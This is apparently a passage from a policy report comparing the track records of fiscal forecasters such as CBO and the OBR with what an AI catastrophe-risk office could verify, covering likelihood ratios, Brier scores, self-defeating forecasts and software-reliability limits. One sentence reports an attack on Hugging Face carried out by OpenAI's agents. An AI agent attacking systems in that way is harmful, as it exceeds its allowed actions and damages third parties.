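CBO also looks for bias, meaning errors that tend to go the same way. It has overestimated the deficit about two-thirds of the time since 1985 and total spending about three-quarters of the time since 1993, but it has overestimated and underestimated revenue about equally often. Longer forecasts are less accurate. In an older evaluation, with data to 2016, CBO found that its projections of total spending were off by an average of 2.3 per cent for the year after a projection and 5.9 per cent for the sixth year. Growth in Medicare and Medicaid spending slowed between 1996 and 2002 and again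 between 2008 and 2014, and CBO took several years to fully include each slowdown in its projections. Even with a new outcome every year, it can take a long time to tell a trend from a few unusual years.

### How the OBR missed by 65 billion pounds

The OBR must by law assess the accuracy of its forecasts at least once a year. In March 2024 it forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in 2024–25, but the government borrowed £152 billion. The difference breaks down as follows, based on figures in the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026).

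| Billion pounds above or below forecast | Receipts | Spending | Effect on borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy differed from the forecast | +20 | +18 | −2 |
| New policy after March 2024 | +1 | +26 | +25 |
| Items moved into or out of the accounts | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Everything else, including models and judgements | −20 | +19 | +40 |
| Total | 0 | +64 | +65 |

(The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

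Receipts came to 1,139 billion pounds, within half a billion of the forecast, but only because two large errors cancelled out. A check of the total alone would have missed both. Pay rose by 5.6 per cent when the OBR had expected 3.1 per cent, which together with other changes in the economy added about 20 billion to receipts. The models overestimated how much tax an economy of that size would pay, mainly from small companies and people who file their own tax returns, and this lowered receipts by about 20 billion.

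Debt interest was 17 billion pounds higher than forecast, mostly because of higher inflation and interest rates. The government also increased departments' budgets after the forecast, which the OBR counts as new policy. But in February 2024 the Treasury knew about 9.5 billion pounds of spending pressures that it had not shared with the OBR. Some of the "policy" row could reasonably be classed as missing information instead, so the division into causes is partly conventional.

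Other forecasters also underestimated borrowing. On a comparable definition, the OBR forecast borrowing of 3.0 per cent of GDP and the average outside forecast was 3.4 per cent, while the outcome was 5.2 per cent. The OBR's error was slightly larger, but the similarity of the errors suggests that a better model alone would not have closed the gap.

The OBR has made several changes in response to this and earlier checks:

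- After energy prices jumped in 2022, it assumed that knock-on rises in wages and other prices would add a quarter to the direct effect on inflation. It later found that the figure was closer to a half, changed the assumption, and updated its wage equations.
- It now forecasts corporation tax from small companies separately from that of larger ones.
- It worked with the Treasury on a forecast of total public sector pay, which it has used since November 2025. Its review of the March 2024 forecast had asked for this.

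Some errors persist after the OBR finds them. It underestimated by 9 billion pounds the accounting adjustments that align the Treasury's spending data with the national accounts. It had found the same problem a year earlier and is still working on it with the Treasury. Checking forecasts is also slow, since this evaluation came out in June 2026, 27 months after the forecast.

### Scores that never resolve

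A forecast resolves when someone can compare it with an outcome. A projection of next year's deficit always resolves, but a cost estimate usually does not.

Elmendorf (2013), then CBO's director, wrote in *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections* that CBO does review its past cost estimates, but that finding the effect of a particular law is often difficult or impossible. Most of the estimates are for bills that Congress never enacts, so there is no outcome to compare them with. Congress may also amend a bill after CBO estimates its cost. Even when a bill passes, its effect may be a small part of a large budget account, and nobody can know for certain what would have happened without it.

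The annual check on totals is too coarse to show whether CBO's estimates for most bills were right. CBO's average error on the deficit is 1.1 per cent of GDP, now about 330 billion dollars. The home care bill in the previous section would have added 27 billion to deficits over five years. That is about 5 billion a year, roughly a sixtieth of the average error, so CBO could have got the bill's cost completely wrong without any visible effect on its record.

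The effect of even a very large package can be hard to check. At the October 2024 Budget, the UK government announced a large rise in spending, partly paid for by higher taxes, and the OBR forecast that the economy would grow by 2 per cent in 2025. It grew by 1.4 per cent. The shortfall was about as large as the boost to demand the OBR had expected from the Budget. The Budget may have done much less than the OBR thought, or it may have worked as expected in an economy that was otherwise weaker. The OBR thinks it unlikely that it underestimated the boost, but says that "the lack of a counterfactual" makes it very difficult to be sure what went wrong.

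Medicare Part D, the prescription drug benefit that Congress created in 2003, is a rare case where a law's projected cost can be compared with its recorded cost. Most laws change existing programmes, but this one set up a new part of Medicare with its own payments and premiums, so its net cost appeared separately in the accounts. CBO had projected that it would cost 552 billion dollars through 2013. By early 2013 CBO put the figure at 358 billion, of which 304 billion was recorded spending and the rest an estimate for the final year.

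The estimate was too high mainly because drug spending had been growing unusually fast and CBO assumed that this would continue for most of the decade. Growth slowed before the programme began in 2006, probably because patents expired on many brand-name drugs and companies introduced few new ones. Fewer people also enrolled than CBO expected. The comparison was useful because CBO could trace the error to assumptions it also needed for other estimates.

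Elmendorf gives a few more cases in which CBO could match an estimate with a result.

| Law | CBO's estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Part D, costs through 2013 | $552 billion | $358 billion |
| Recovery Act of 2009, spending through 2012 | $519 billion | $555 billion |
| Emergency unemployment benefits through 2012 (12 laws) | $199 billion | $208 billion |
| Sales of radio spectrum under a 1997 law | about $25 billion | about a third less |
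| Sales of radio spectrum under a 2005 law | about $25 billion | about 30 per cent more |

Three of the five estimates missed by roughly 30 per cent or more, a much larger error than CBO usually makes in forecasting total revenue or spending. The comparison is not quite fair, because a single programme is harder to forecast than a total and some of these estimates covered a decade. The laws in the table are also unusual in that each involved money CBO could track separately, so they give little idea of how accurate CBO is about the hundreds of bills that adjust something already in the budget.

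As part of its routine work in 2025, CBO checked its economic forecasts and its projections of deficits and debt against outcomes. For cost estimates, CBO says it explained how each one differed from earlier estimates of similar provisions in the same session of Congress. This helps legislators see whether CBO is consistent, but it compares estimates with each other rather than with outcomes.

### What the OBR has learned from tax avoidance

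Britain has the same difficulty. The OBR does not routinely re-cost measures already in force, because there are so many and the number keeps growing, according to its *Policy costings and our forecast* (2014). It revises a costing when new evidence shows a large error. In 2013 it reduced the expected yield from a tax agreement with Switzerland after receiving new evidence from the Swiss banking authority. The OBR has rated the uncertainty of every costing since 2014. It has published what it calls "a small number" of papers evaluating past costings.

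One of those papers, *Anti-avoidance costings* (Johal and Sousa, 2016), looks at 59 measures against tax avoidance and evasion that the government announced and put into effect between 2010 and 2015. Many raised about as much as expected, but more fell short than exceeded expectations, and there were large errors in both directions. A 2012 package aimed at people who held expensive homes through companies was originally costed at 270 million pounds, and the OBR later reported an estimated yield of about 900 million. Detailed data from HMRC, the tax authority, showed that the costing had badly underestimated the number and value of these homes.

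The OBR typically gives anti-avoidance measures its highest uncertainty ratings, partly because the people they target are already changing their behaviour to pay less tax and may find a new route once the government closes the old one. The other reason is that the tax has gone uncollected, so data on its size is less reliable. An AI risk office would face both problems when estimating a safeguard's effect, since attackers adapt too and successful misuse may go unrecorded. But when an anti-avoidance measure works, the tax authority collects some money, which officials can sometimes count. When a safeguard works, the attack does not happen, so there is no similar amount to count.

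### A bill to require follow-ups

U.S. Congress's *CBO Scoring Accountability Act* (2025), House bill H.R. 2666, would have CBO publish an analysis of every major law each year for ten years after its enactment. Each analysis would compare the law's costs and revenue with CBO's earlier estimates and explain any provision for which the two differed by 10 per cent or more. A law would count as major if its projected effect on benefit spending or revenue reached 0.25 per cent of GDP, now about 75 billion dollars a year. Representative Andy Barr introduced the bill on 7 April 2025, and it went to the House Budget Committee the same day. By June 2026 it had gone no further, according to Congress Docket's tracking page, *CBO Scoring Accountability Act* (2025).

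The bill would not solve the problem of the missing counterfactual. It would require CBO to produce "an estimate" of the law's costs each year, but describes those figures as "the actual costs". CBO would in effect be comparing its old estimate with a newer one. The newer one would use more data and probably be better, but it would still depend on a judgement about what would have happened without the law.

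*New Legislation Seeks Greater Accountability for CBO's Estimates*, an article from the taxpayers' advocacy group NTUF, supports the bill partly by citing the electric vehicle tax credit in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. CBO first estimated that the credit would cost about 14 billion dollars over a decade. The article cites later estimates of about 200 billion from CBO and about 400 billion from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university forecasting group. Part of the increase came from how the Treasury treated leased cars. Congress would surely have wanted a review to report an error that large. But the later figures are also forecasts, and no review can check them against the full ten-year cost because Congress repealed the credit in 2025.

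NTUF also cites the Affordable Care Act's expansion of Medicaid. CBO projected 16 million new enrollees by 2019, assuming that every state would take part, and NTUF says enrolment reached 15 million with only about three-fifths of the states. The total was close to the projection, but it came from far fewer states than CBO had assumed. NTUF accepts that such reviews may be difficult, but argues that CBO would learn from them how policies work in practice. That seems right for very large laws, and the bill sensibly covers only those.

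### What remains of the contrast with AI

Fiscal forecasters can check their forecasts of budget totals against outcomes, but they mostly cannot check their estimates of what a single measure did. This weakens a common objection to an AI risk office, that nobody could check its scores. The office's figure for one model would correspond to a cost estimate, and Congress has used cost estimates for fifty years although it can seldom find out whether they were right. It would be unfair to compare CBO's record on the deficit, which is a total, with an AI risk office's record on a single model.

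Even a catastrophe might not show whether a model's risk score was accurate. Investigators might learn from the developer's logs that the attackers used the model, but they would still have to judge whether the attackers would have succeeded with a rival's model or none. Elmendorf described the same difficulty with laws that change existing programmes.

Fiscal and AI risk forecasts still differ in whether their totals can be checked. CBO's cost estimates share many assumptions with its baseline, such as wage growth, interest rates and the number of people who will claim a benefit, and CBO can check those assumptions against the accounts every year. If CBO has misjudged the growth of health spending, Medicare's accounts will eventually show it, and CBO can correct its estimate of the next health bill. There are no yearly accounts for checking an estimate of the chance of catastrophe from all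 AI systems together.

An error in a budget forecast has a size and a direction, and the total is made up of hundreds of lines that can each be checked against an outcome. The OBR could therefore see that its receipts forecast was right for the wrong reasons. An AI risk office would know only whether a catastrophe had happened, unless it also forecast smaller events that happen often enough to check.

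CBO's annual accuracy check tests the economic forecast and the cost of existing programmes, but it seldom isolates CBO's judgement of how people will respond to a new law, which is often the hardest part of a cost estimate. Most of an AI risk estimate would depend on how attackers respond to a new tool.

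## What years without a catastrophe can show

At the end of most years, the only fact an AI risk office could compare with its forecast would be that no catastrophe had happened. That would be very weak evidence that the risk is low.

### Three ways for a forecast to stay open

The most common reason a catastrophe forecast is hard to check is that no catastrophe happens. A one-year forecast still resolves at the end of the year, but a year without a catastrophe hardly helps anyone choose between an office that estimated the risk at 1 per cent and one that estimated it at 0.1 per cent, because both expected that result.

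Harm may also happen without anyone being able to tell whether an AI system contributed. Suppose criminals shut down a payments network and cause two billion dollars of damage. Under SB 53 this is a catastrophe only if a frontier model materially contributed. If the criminals ran a model on their own computers and wiped them afterwards, investigators may never learn whether it did. According to Jackson and colleagues, disagreement between incident records also makes it hard to backtest a risk model (to run it on past years and compare its results with what happened).

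Missed cases lower the recorded rate. If AI contributes to a catastrophe in 1 per cent of years and investigators can prove its role in half of those cases, the recorded rate will eventually settle near 0.5 per cent, and an office that correctly estimated 1 per cent will seem to have overstated the risk twofold. Investigators can prove AI's role more easily when the developer keeps logs and shares them, as OpenAI did when METR investigated an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

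The worst catastrophes would destroy the institutions that check forecasts. If a catastrophe killed everyone or brought down the government, an office would neither gain nor lose reputation, whether it had put the risk at 5 per cent or 0.01 per cent. A forecaster that cared only about its reputation could therefore leave such outcomes out of its estimate without penalty.

That problem does not arise at the lower legal threshold. An incident that injured 60 people or caused just over a billion dollars of damage would leave the courts, the insurers and the office itself in place, so someone could date the event, investigate it and score the forecast. The main difficulty at this level is how long the office would have to wait.

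### What ten quiet years are worth

Suppose one office puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and another puts it at 0.1 per cent (both numbers are invented). The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 0.99 if the first office is right and 0.999 if the second is. Such a year is therefore 0.999 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.009 times as likely under the second estimate as under the first. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and it measures how strongly an observation favours one claim over another.

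If the years are independent, the yearly ratios multiply, so ten years without a catastrophe favour the lower figure by (0.999 ÷ 0.99)^10, or about 1.09 to 1. Someone who first thought the two offices equally likely to be right would now give the office with the lower figure a 52 per cent chance.

To find how long stronger evidence would take, let p be the higher yearly probability, q the lower one, and K the strength of evidence wanted. The number of quiet years needed is

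n = ln K ÷ ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

If one estimate of annual risk is 1 per cent and another is 0.1 per cent, it would take about 331 years without a catastrophe to give evidence of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower estimate. This is ln 20, about 3.0, divided by ln(0.999/0.99), about 0.00905.

| The two estimates of yearly risk | Evidence for the lower one after ten quiet years | Quiet years needed for 20 to 1 |
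|---|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | 2.6 to 1 | 31 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 1.09 to 1 | 331 |
| 0.1% and 0.01% | 1.009 to 1 | about 3,300 |

When both probabilities are small, n is close to ln K ÷ (p − q), so dividing both estimates by ten makes the wait ten times as long. The last row shows the dispute from the start of this report, where an office estimates one in 1,000 and a developer estimates one in 10,000.

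A catastrophe is ten times as likely in a given year if the annual risk is 1 per cent than if it is 0.1 per cent. One catastrophe would therefore favour the higher figure by 10 to 1, enough to offset the evidence from about 254 years without one.

The error in a deficit forecast can be measured every year. Suppose that two fiscal councils' forecasts always differ by 2 per cent of GDP, and that one council is right on average, with CBO's usual error of about 1.1 per cent. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent from year to year, about three years of outcomes would typically give evidence of 20 to 1 for the better council. Real errors tend to persist for a few years, so the wait would be longer, but it would still be years rather than centuries.

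### The same comparison with a Brier score

Forecasting competitions often score answers to yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, (f − y)², where f is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) show in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster who knows the true probability q and reports it can expect a score of q(1 − q). The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

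| Forecast | Score in a quiet year | Score in a year with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 |

The office that published 0.1 per cent leads after the first quiet year and gains more with each further one. One catastrophe gives the other office as large a gain as the first office makes in about 181 quiet years. But if the true risk is 1 per cent a year, there is a 61 per cent chance of no catastrophe in the first fifty years (0.99^50), in which case the less accurate office would still be ahead, and an office that published zero would be ahead of both.

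These scores also look excellent. A forecaster who answers every question with 50 per cent scores 0.25 each time, so a score of 0.0001 suggests great skill, but anyone can get it by giving a 1 per cent probability to a rare event that then doesn't happen. Sempere and Lawsen show that forecasters who want a good average Brier score do best to avoid questions with middling probabilities, even when they know the exact probability. An office judged on its average score could improve it by adding forecasts of unlikely disasters.

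### How many quiet years a low figure needs

A developer might want to know whether the record supports its own figure, without comparing it with anyone else's. If the yearly risk is r, the chance of n quiet years is (1 − r)^n. When that chance falls to 5 per cent, statisticians say that the quiet record supports a risk below r at 95 per cent confidence. So

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − r)

which is close to 3 ÷ r when r is small. A risk below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent system-years without an event. Ten quiet years of one system support only a risk below 26 per cent a year, and a hundred support a risk below 3 per cent.

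A system-year is one model in use for one year, however many copies the developer runs, because the risk is that the model contributes to a catastrophe anywhere. With fifty comparable models always in use worldwide, accumulating 30,000 system-years would take 600 years. The models would also have to be independent, and they are not, because the same attackers target several of them and developers copy each other's training methods and safeguards.

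Two software engineers reached a similar result for computers that control aircraft and reactors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what someone could conclude from a period of testing without any failure. If the observer has no prior belief about the program, the chance that it will run for a further time t, after running for a time t₀ without failing, is

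t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After ten years without a catastrophe, then, the chance that the next ten will also pass without one is one half. Few people would accept such a pessimistic forecast for AI, but their reasons for rejecting it would have to come from something other than the lack of catastrophes so far.

Littlewood and Strigini also worked out how an observer's starting belief affects the estimate. Their formula treats the belief as if the observer had already seen a failures in b years, so the expected rate is a ÷ b. After x failures in a further t years, it becomes (a + x) ÷ (b + t). Suppose the AI risk office starts with a belief equivalent to having seen one catastrophe in 1,000 years, and the developer with one equivalent to one in 10,000. After ten years without a catastrophe, the office's estimate is 1 in 1,010 per year and the developer's is 1 in 10,010. If one catastrophe happened in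 those ten years, both estimates would roughly double and still differ about tenfold. In this example, the ten-year record hardly affects the dispute, because the gap between the estimates comes almost entirely from what each side believed beforehand.

### New systems every few months

These calculations assume that every year repeats the same trial with the same risk. Frontier models last for months, and developers change their safeguards, tools and users during that time. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) that a changing failure rate makes testing harder, because the tester has to estimate the rate separately for each point in time.

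Repairs cause a similar problem. Programmers who fix a fault may introduce a new one, and Littlewood and Strigini found that the only way to be confident in the repaired program was to run it for a long time without a failure. A developer that retrains a model or adjusts its filters after an incident is in the same position. The model's record before the change is some evidence about the new version, but nobody knows how much.

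A developer could instead argue that its methods are safe because no model built with them has ever contributed to a catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this argument too. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the chance that the next product will also succeed is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After 20 models, that is 21 in 22, which leaves a 4.5 per cent chance of failure. Reducing that chance to one in 10,000 would take about 10,000 models. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this result optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. AI developers also deliberately make each new model more capable, so it differs from the earlier ones in at least that respect.

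The world outside the model also changes. Jackson and colleagues write that attackers and defenders change their practices from month to month, and that an analysis of one typical attack may not cover even a single year. A 2025 without a catastrophe might mean that AI models were safe, or that few criminals had yet learned to use them.

### Warnings that prevent what they warn about

A high score is supposed to make someone act, and that action can make the score wrong. Suppose a new model would carry a 3 per cent risk if released as it is, and its developer adds safeguards, which cut the risk to 0.1 per cent, only when the office publishes a figure above 1 per cent. Any figure above 1 per cent would then be too high, because the developer would add the safeguards and the true risk would be 0.1 per cent. Any figure of 1 per cent or less would be too low, because the developer would do nothing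 and the true risk would be 3 per cent.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, study forecasts that change their own outcomes. Their main example is a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads a government to impose social distancing, and cases then do not rise. They define a correct forecast as one that matches the probability of the outcome once the forecast is published, and they show that sometimes no such forecast exists.

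Their remedy is a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each action that people might take in response. In the example, the office would publish a probability of 3 per cent if the developer releases the model as it is and 0.1 per cent if it adds the safeguards. Both stay true whatever the developer does. Climate scientists do this when they forecast temperatures under several emissions paths. CBO's projections are also conditional, on current law staying in place, so if an alarming projection leads Congress to raise taxes and the deficit falls, that doesn't show CBO was wrong.

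The remedy works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the listed actions. This could fail for AI because attackers can also read the office's report. If it gives a figure of 3 per cent for release without safeguards, they might learn which model to try or decide to steal an unprotected copy. The office could keep some of its reasoning confidential, but outsiders would then find it harder to check.

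Also, only one of the two forecasts can be checked against an outcome. If the developer adds the safeguards, the 3 per cent forecast can't be tested, like a cost estimate for a bill that Congress never enacts.

Scoring only the forecast for the option that was chosen also gives forecasters a reason to lie, even under a proper scoring rule. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work, in which a decision-maker picks whichever of two options the forecaster rates more likely to succeed. The true chances of success are 50 and 25 per cent. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the decision-maker chooses the first option and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely rates the first option at 20 per cent, the decision-maker chooses the second and the expected score improves to 0.19. The false forecast is never scored, because nobody tries the first option.

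An AI risk office could do the same by exaggerating the risk of releasing a model. The developer would hold it back, no catastrophe would follow, and the office would be scored on its forecast for an unreleased model. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot in general prevent this and propose two alternatives.

One option is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turned out, with a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in value between the available actions, or the forecaster would again try to influence the choice. This aligns the forecaster's interest with the decision-maker's, but setting the bonus requires knowing roughly how large that difference is. During a run of years without a catastrophe, the forecasters who had let the most models through would earn the most.

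The other is to remove the part of the score that comes from the difficulty of the question. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is

(p − f)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second is the unpredictability of the event, which tempts a forecaster to steer people towards easy cases. Boeken and colleagues estimate the first term alone from repeated outcomes, and they need at least two outcomes for every action. Their method corrects the incentive on average over many trials, but if all the outcomes are "no catastrophe", the estimate is f² and the lowest forecast again gets the best score.

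Some good forecasts will therefore always look bad. Sempere and Lawsen similarly argue that the Ebola forecast that leads to the fewest deaths may not be the most accurate one. An office that reliably frightened developers into adding safeguards could be very valuable and still have a record of warnings that did not come true.

### Histories that nobody survived to record

Geologists estimate how often giant volcanoes erupt by counting past eruptions. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this method underestimates how often catastrophes that kill all observers occur, because only people whose history was mild enough to leave them alive can do the counting.

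In an invented example, 1,000 worlds each have a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe over some period, and a quarter of the worlds that are hit survive. On average, 800 worlds have no catastrophe, 50 have one and survive, and 150 die out. Only about 6 per cent of the 850 surviving worlds have had a catastrophe, although the chance was 20 per cent. If catastrophes always killed everyone, no surviving world would have had one, however high the risk.

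Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, uses a similar volcano model and denies that this biases estimates of risk. One argument against the bias is that survival is evidence of lower risk. In a second group of 1,000 worlds, where the chance of a catastrophe is only 2 per cent, about 980 have a quiet period, compared with 800 in the first group. Someone who knows only that their world exists and has been quiet should therefore favour the lower risk by 980 to 800, or about 1.22 to 1. This ordinary likelihood ratio, (1 − 0.02) ÷ (1 − 0.20), does not depend on how many worlds survive a catastrophe.

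The two sides differ on whether observers should treat their own survival as evidence or take it for granted. If they take it for granted, they compare the share of surviving worlds that were quiet, which is 94 per cent in the first group and 99.5 per cent in the second. The ratio then falls to about 1.06 to 1. If catastrophes are always fatal, it falls to exactly 1, and observers learn nothing from quiet years. Treating survival as evidence seems better, because people in high-risk worlds are less likely to survive.

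This dispute matters little for an AI risk office. Ten years without a catastrophe favour an annual risk of 0.1 per cent over one of 1 per cent by at most 1.09 to 1, so the question is whether the evidence is worth that much or nothing. The argument that it is worth nothing applies only to catastrophes that would kill almost everyone, since an event at SB 53's threshold would leave nearly everyone alive to record it.

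### How engineers dealt with the same limit

Regulators approve aircraft and nuclear plants without enough operating experience to confirm that they meet the required failure rates. In the early 1990s, the most quoted requirement was that a critical system on an airliner should have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli considered a related target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for one copy of a system to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

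They concluded that engineers had to either ask for less reliability or give up on measuring it by experiment, and they liked neither option. The aviation authorities gave up on measuring it. The certification standard for airliner software set no numerical requirements for software errors, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results, and asked for good engineering practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini objected that the authorities were demanding a very low failure rate and then accepting evidence that could not establish it. *Design for Validation* quotes the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which had certified the Airbus A320, as admitting that the authority could not check the aircraft's software to a fully verifiable level.

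Like the aviation standard, most AI developers' safety frameworks list tests and precautions without estimating the remaining risk. This method may well produce good systems. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after 20 years and complained that the industry had still collected little evidence of how well its recommended practices worked. They also found that reliability requirements had become stricter without matching progress in checking whether systems met them. The protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant had needed a failure probability of one in ten million each time it was called upon, and the system for a newer British reactor design needed one in a billion. If a legislature sets an AI risk limit of one in a million, developers will be able to write reports that claim to meet it, and years without a catastrophe will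 not show that those claims are false.

British nuclear regulators chose the other option. Under their guidelines in the early 1990s, operators could never assume in a safety case that critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, whatever evidence they produced. If the plant needed to be safer than that, the operator had to add separate safety mechanisms. *Design for Validation* describes the same principle for aircraft. Under this principle, engineers design a system so that its reliability does not depend directly on anything they cannot accurately measure.

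The limit of one in 10,000 is also practical to test. Showing it at 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, which a laboratory can run, while one in a billion would take about three billion. The calculation for AI also gives 30,000, but in years, which nobody can speed up. Faster computers have since made long simulations quicker, although Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that doubt then shifts to whether the simulator and the program that judges its results are correct.

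An AI risk office could copy the rule by refusing to credit any developer's safeguards with stopping more than 99 in 100 attackers. A model with a 3 per cent risk without safeguards could then score no lower than about 0.03 per cent. To score lower, the developer would need a barrier outside its own product, such as DNA synthesis companies screening their customers' orders. Supporting a claim of 99 in 100 is practical, since it takes about 300 attempts in a row that the safeguards stop.

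The extra barriers have to fail for different reasons. Two safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts would fail together once in 10,000 only if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different programmers had trouble with the same hard cases. An AI developer's input filter and output filter could share a weakness in the same way, especially if the developer trained both on the same examples.

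A record with no catastrophe can hide such a weakness. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent and rate the system several hundred times safer than it was.

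Reactor software and AI safeguards also differ in where the difficult inputs come from. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test results apply only if the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use. Reactor emergencies aren't designed to exploit software bugs, but an attacker keeps trying new requests until one works and may tell others how to repeat it. The safeguards then no longer stop 99 attackers in 100, and the 300 successful tests are evidence only of how well they worked before.

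## Track records built on events that do happen

If catastrophes are too rare to give an AI risk office a track record, the office could build one from events that happen more often. It could forecast developments a year or two ahead, predict what other forecasters think, count near misses, or run experiments on single steps of an attack. All four give results soon enough to score a forecaster. It is hard to show, though, that someone who does well on them also gives better estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

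### Questions that resolve in a few years

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons or climate, or superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to two years. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with people of their own type, then joined mixed groups, and could revise their forecasts after each stage (Clancy 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*).

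The experts and superforecasters disagreed about the long run. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1 per cent, and the groups were furthest apart on AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. Policy can depend on which group is right. Clancy estimates that the experts put the yearly risk of extinction from engineered pathogens 140 times as high as the superforecasters did. In one version of Clancy's model, the experts' figure means that faster scientific progress isn't worth the risk for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters'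 figure, that is true only for someone who values the future far more.

Accuracy on shorter-term questions might have shown which group to believe. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results. Both groups had underestimated AI, giving low probabilities to results that AI systems later achieved.

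| Result that AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

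Multiplied together, the four likelihood ratios favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which is much stronger evidence than the 1.09 to 1 that ten years without a catastrophe provide. But the four results are not independent, because they all reflect one general surprise about the speed of AI progress. The actual strength of the evidence is somewhere between 3.7 to 1 and 65 to 1, and it concerns who understood the speed of AI progress, which is only one input to an estimate of the danger.

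Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost 7.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 4.50 and the median expert 3.50. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

The institute then compared participants' accuracy on short-run questions with their beliefs about the various long-run risks and found that the correlations were all close to zero. A legislature that staffed its AI risk office with the most accurate quarter of participants would have gotten roughly the same risk figures as one that hired the least accurate quarter.

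Forecasting skill could still be useful for estimating catastrophe despite this result. The participants were so close in accuracy that 38 questions could hardly rank them, and a noisy ranking will show little correlation with anything. The questions were also a poor test of insight. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule with no knowledge of the subject can do very well on such questions, just as an office that always forecasts zero can get good Brier scores.

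Short questions can still screen out weak forecasters. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly level with the bottom 3 per cent. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. An AI risk office could therefore require its forecasters to pass a test on short questions and publish the median of a panel. But it could not use the test to decide between a panel member who says 1 per cent and one who says 0.01 per cent.

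Forecasters who are skilled with probabilities like 30 or 70 per cent may also not be skilled with very small ones. In a survey of the public described in the tournament announcement, people who gave the chance of extinction as odds gave estimates about a million times lower than people who gave a percentage. A member of the institute's staff said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that experts and superforecasters were probably less prone to it. Morris, writing with the tournament's organisers, proposes testing forecasters in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probability of a rare event. An AI risk office could test its own staff this way in a few weeks.

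### What the 2030 questions could change

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written on the dangers of advanced AI, will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent. If he does, the result favours the experts by 9 to 1. If he does not, it favours the superforecasters by 0.99 ÷ 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1, the same ratio as for ten years without a catastrophe.

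Many of the other questions will be less informative. Morris reports that experts and superforecasters often agreed on the short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the existential risks those questions were meant to predict. If worried and unworried people expect the same thing in 2030, seeing it happen cannot show which of them is right about 2100.

In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

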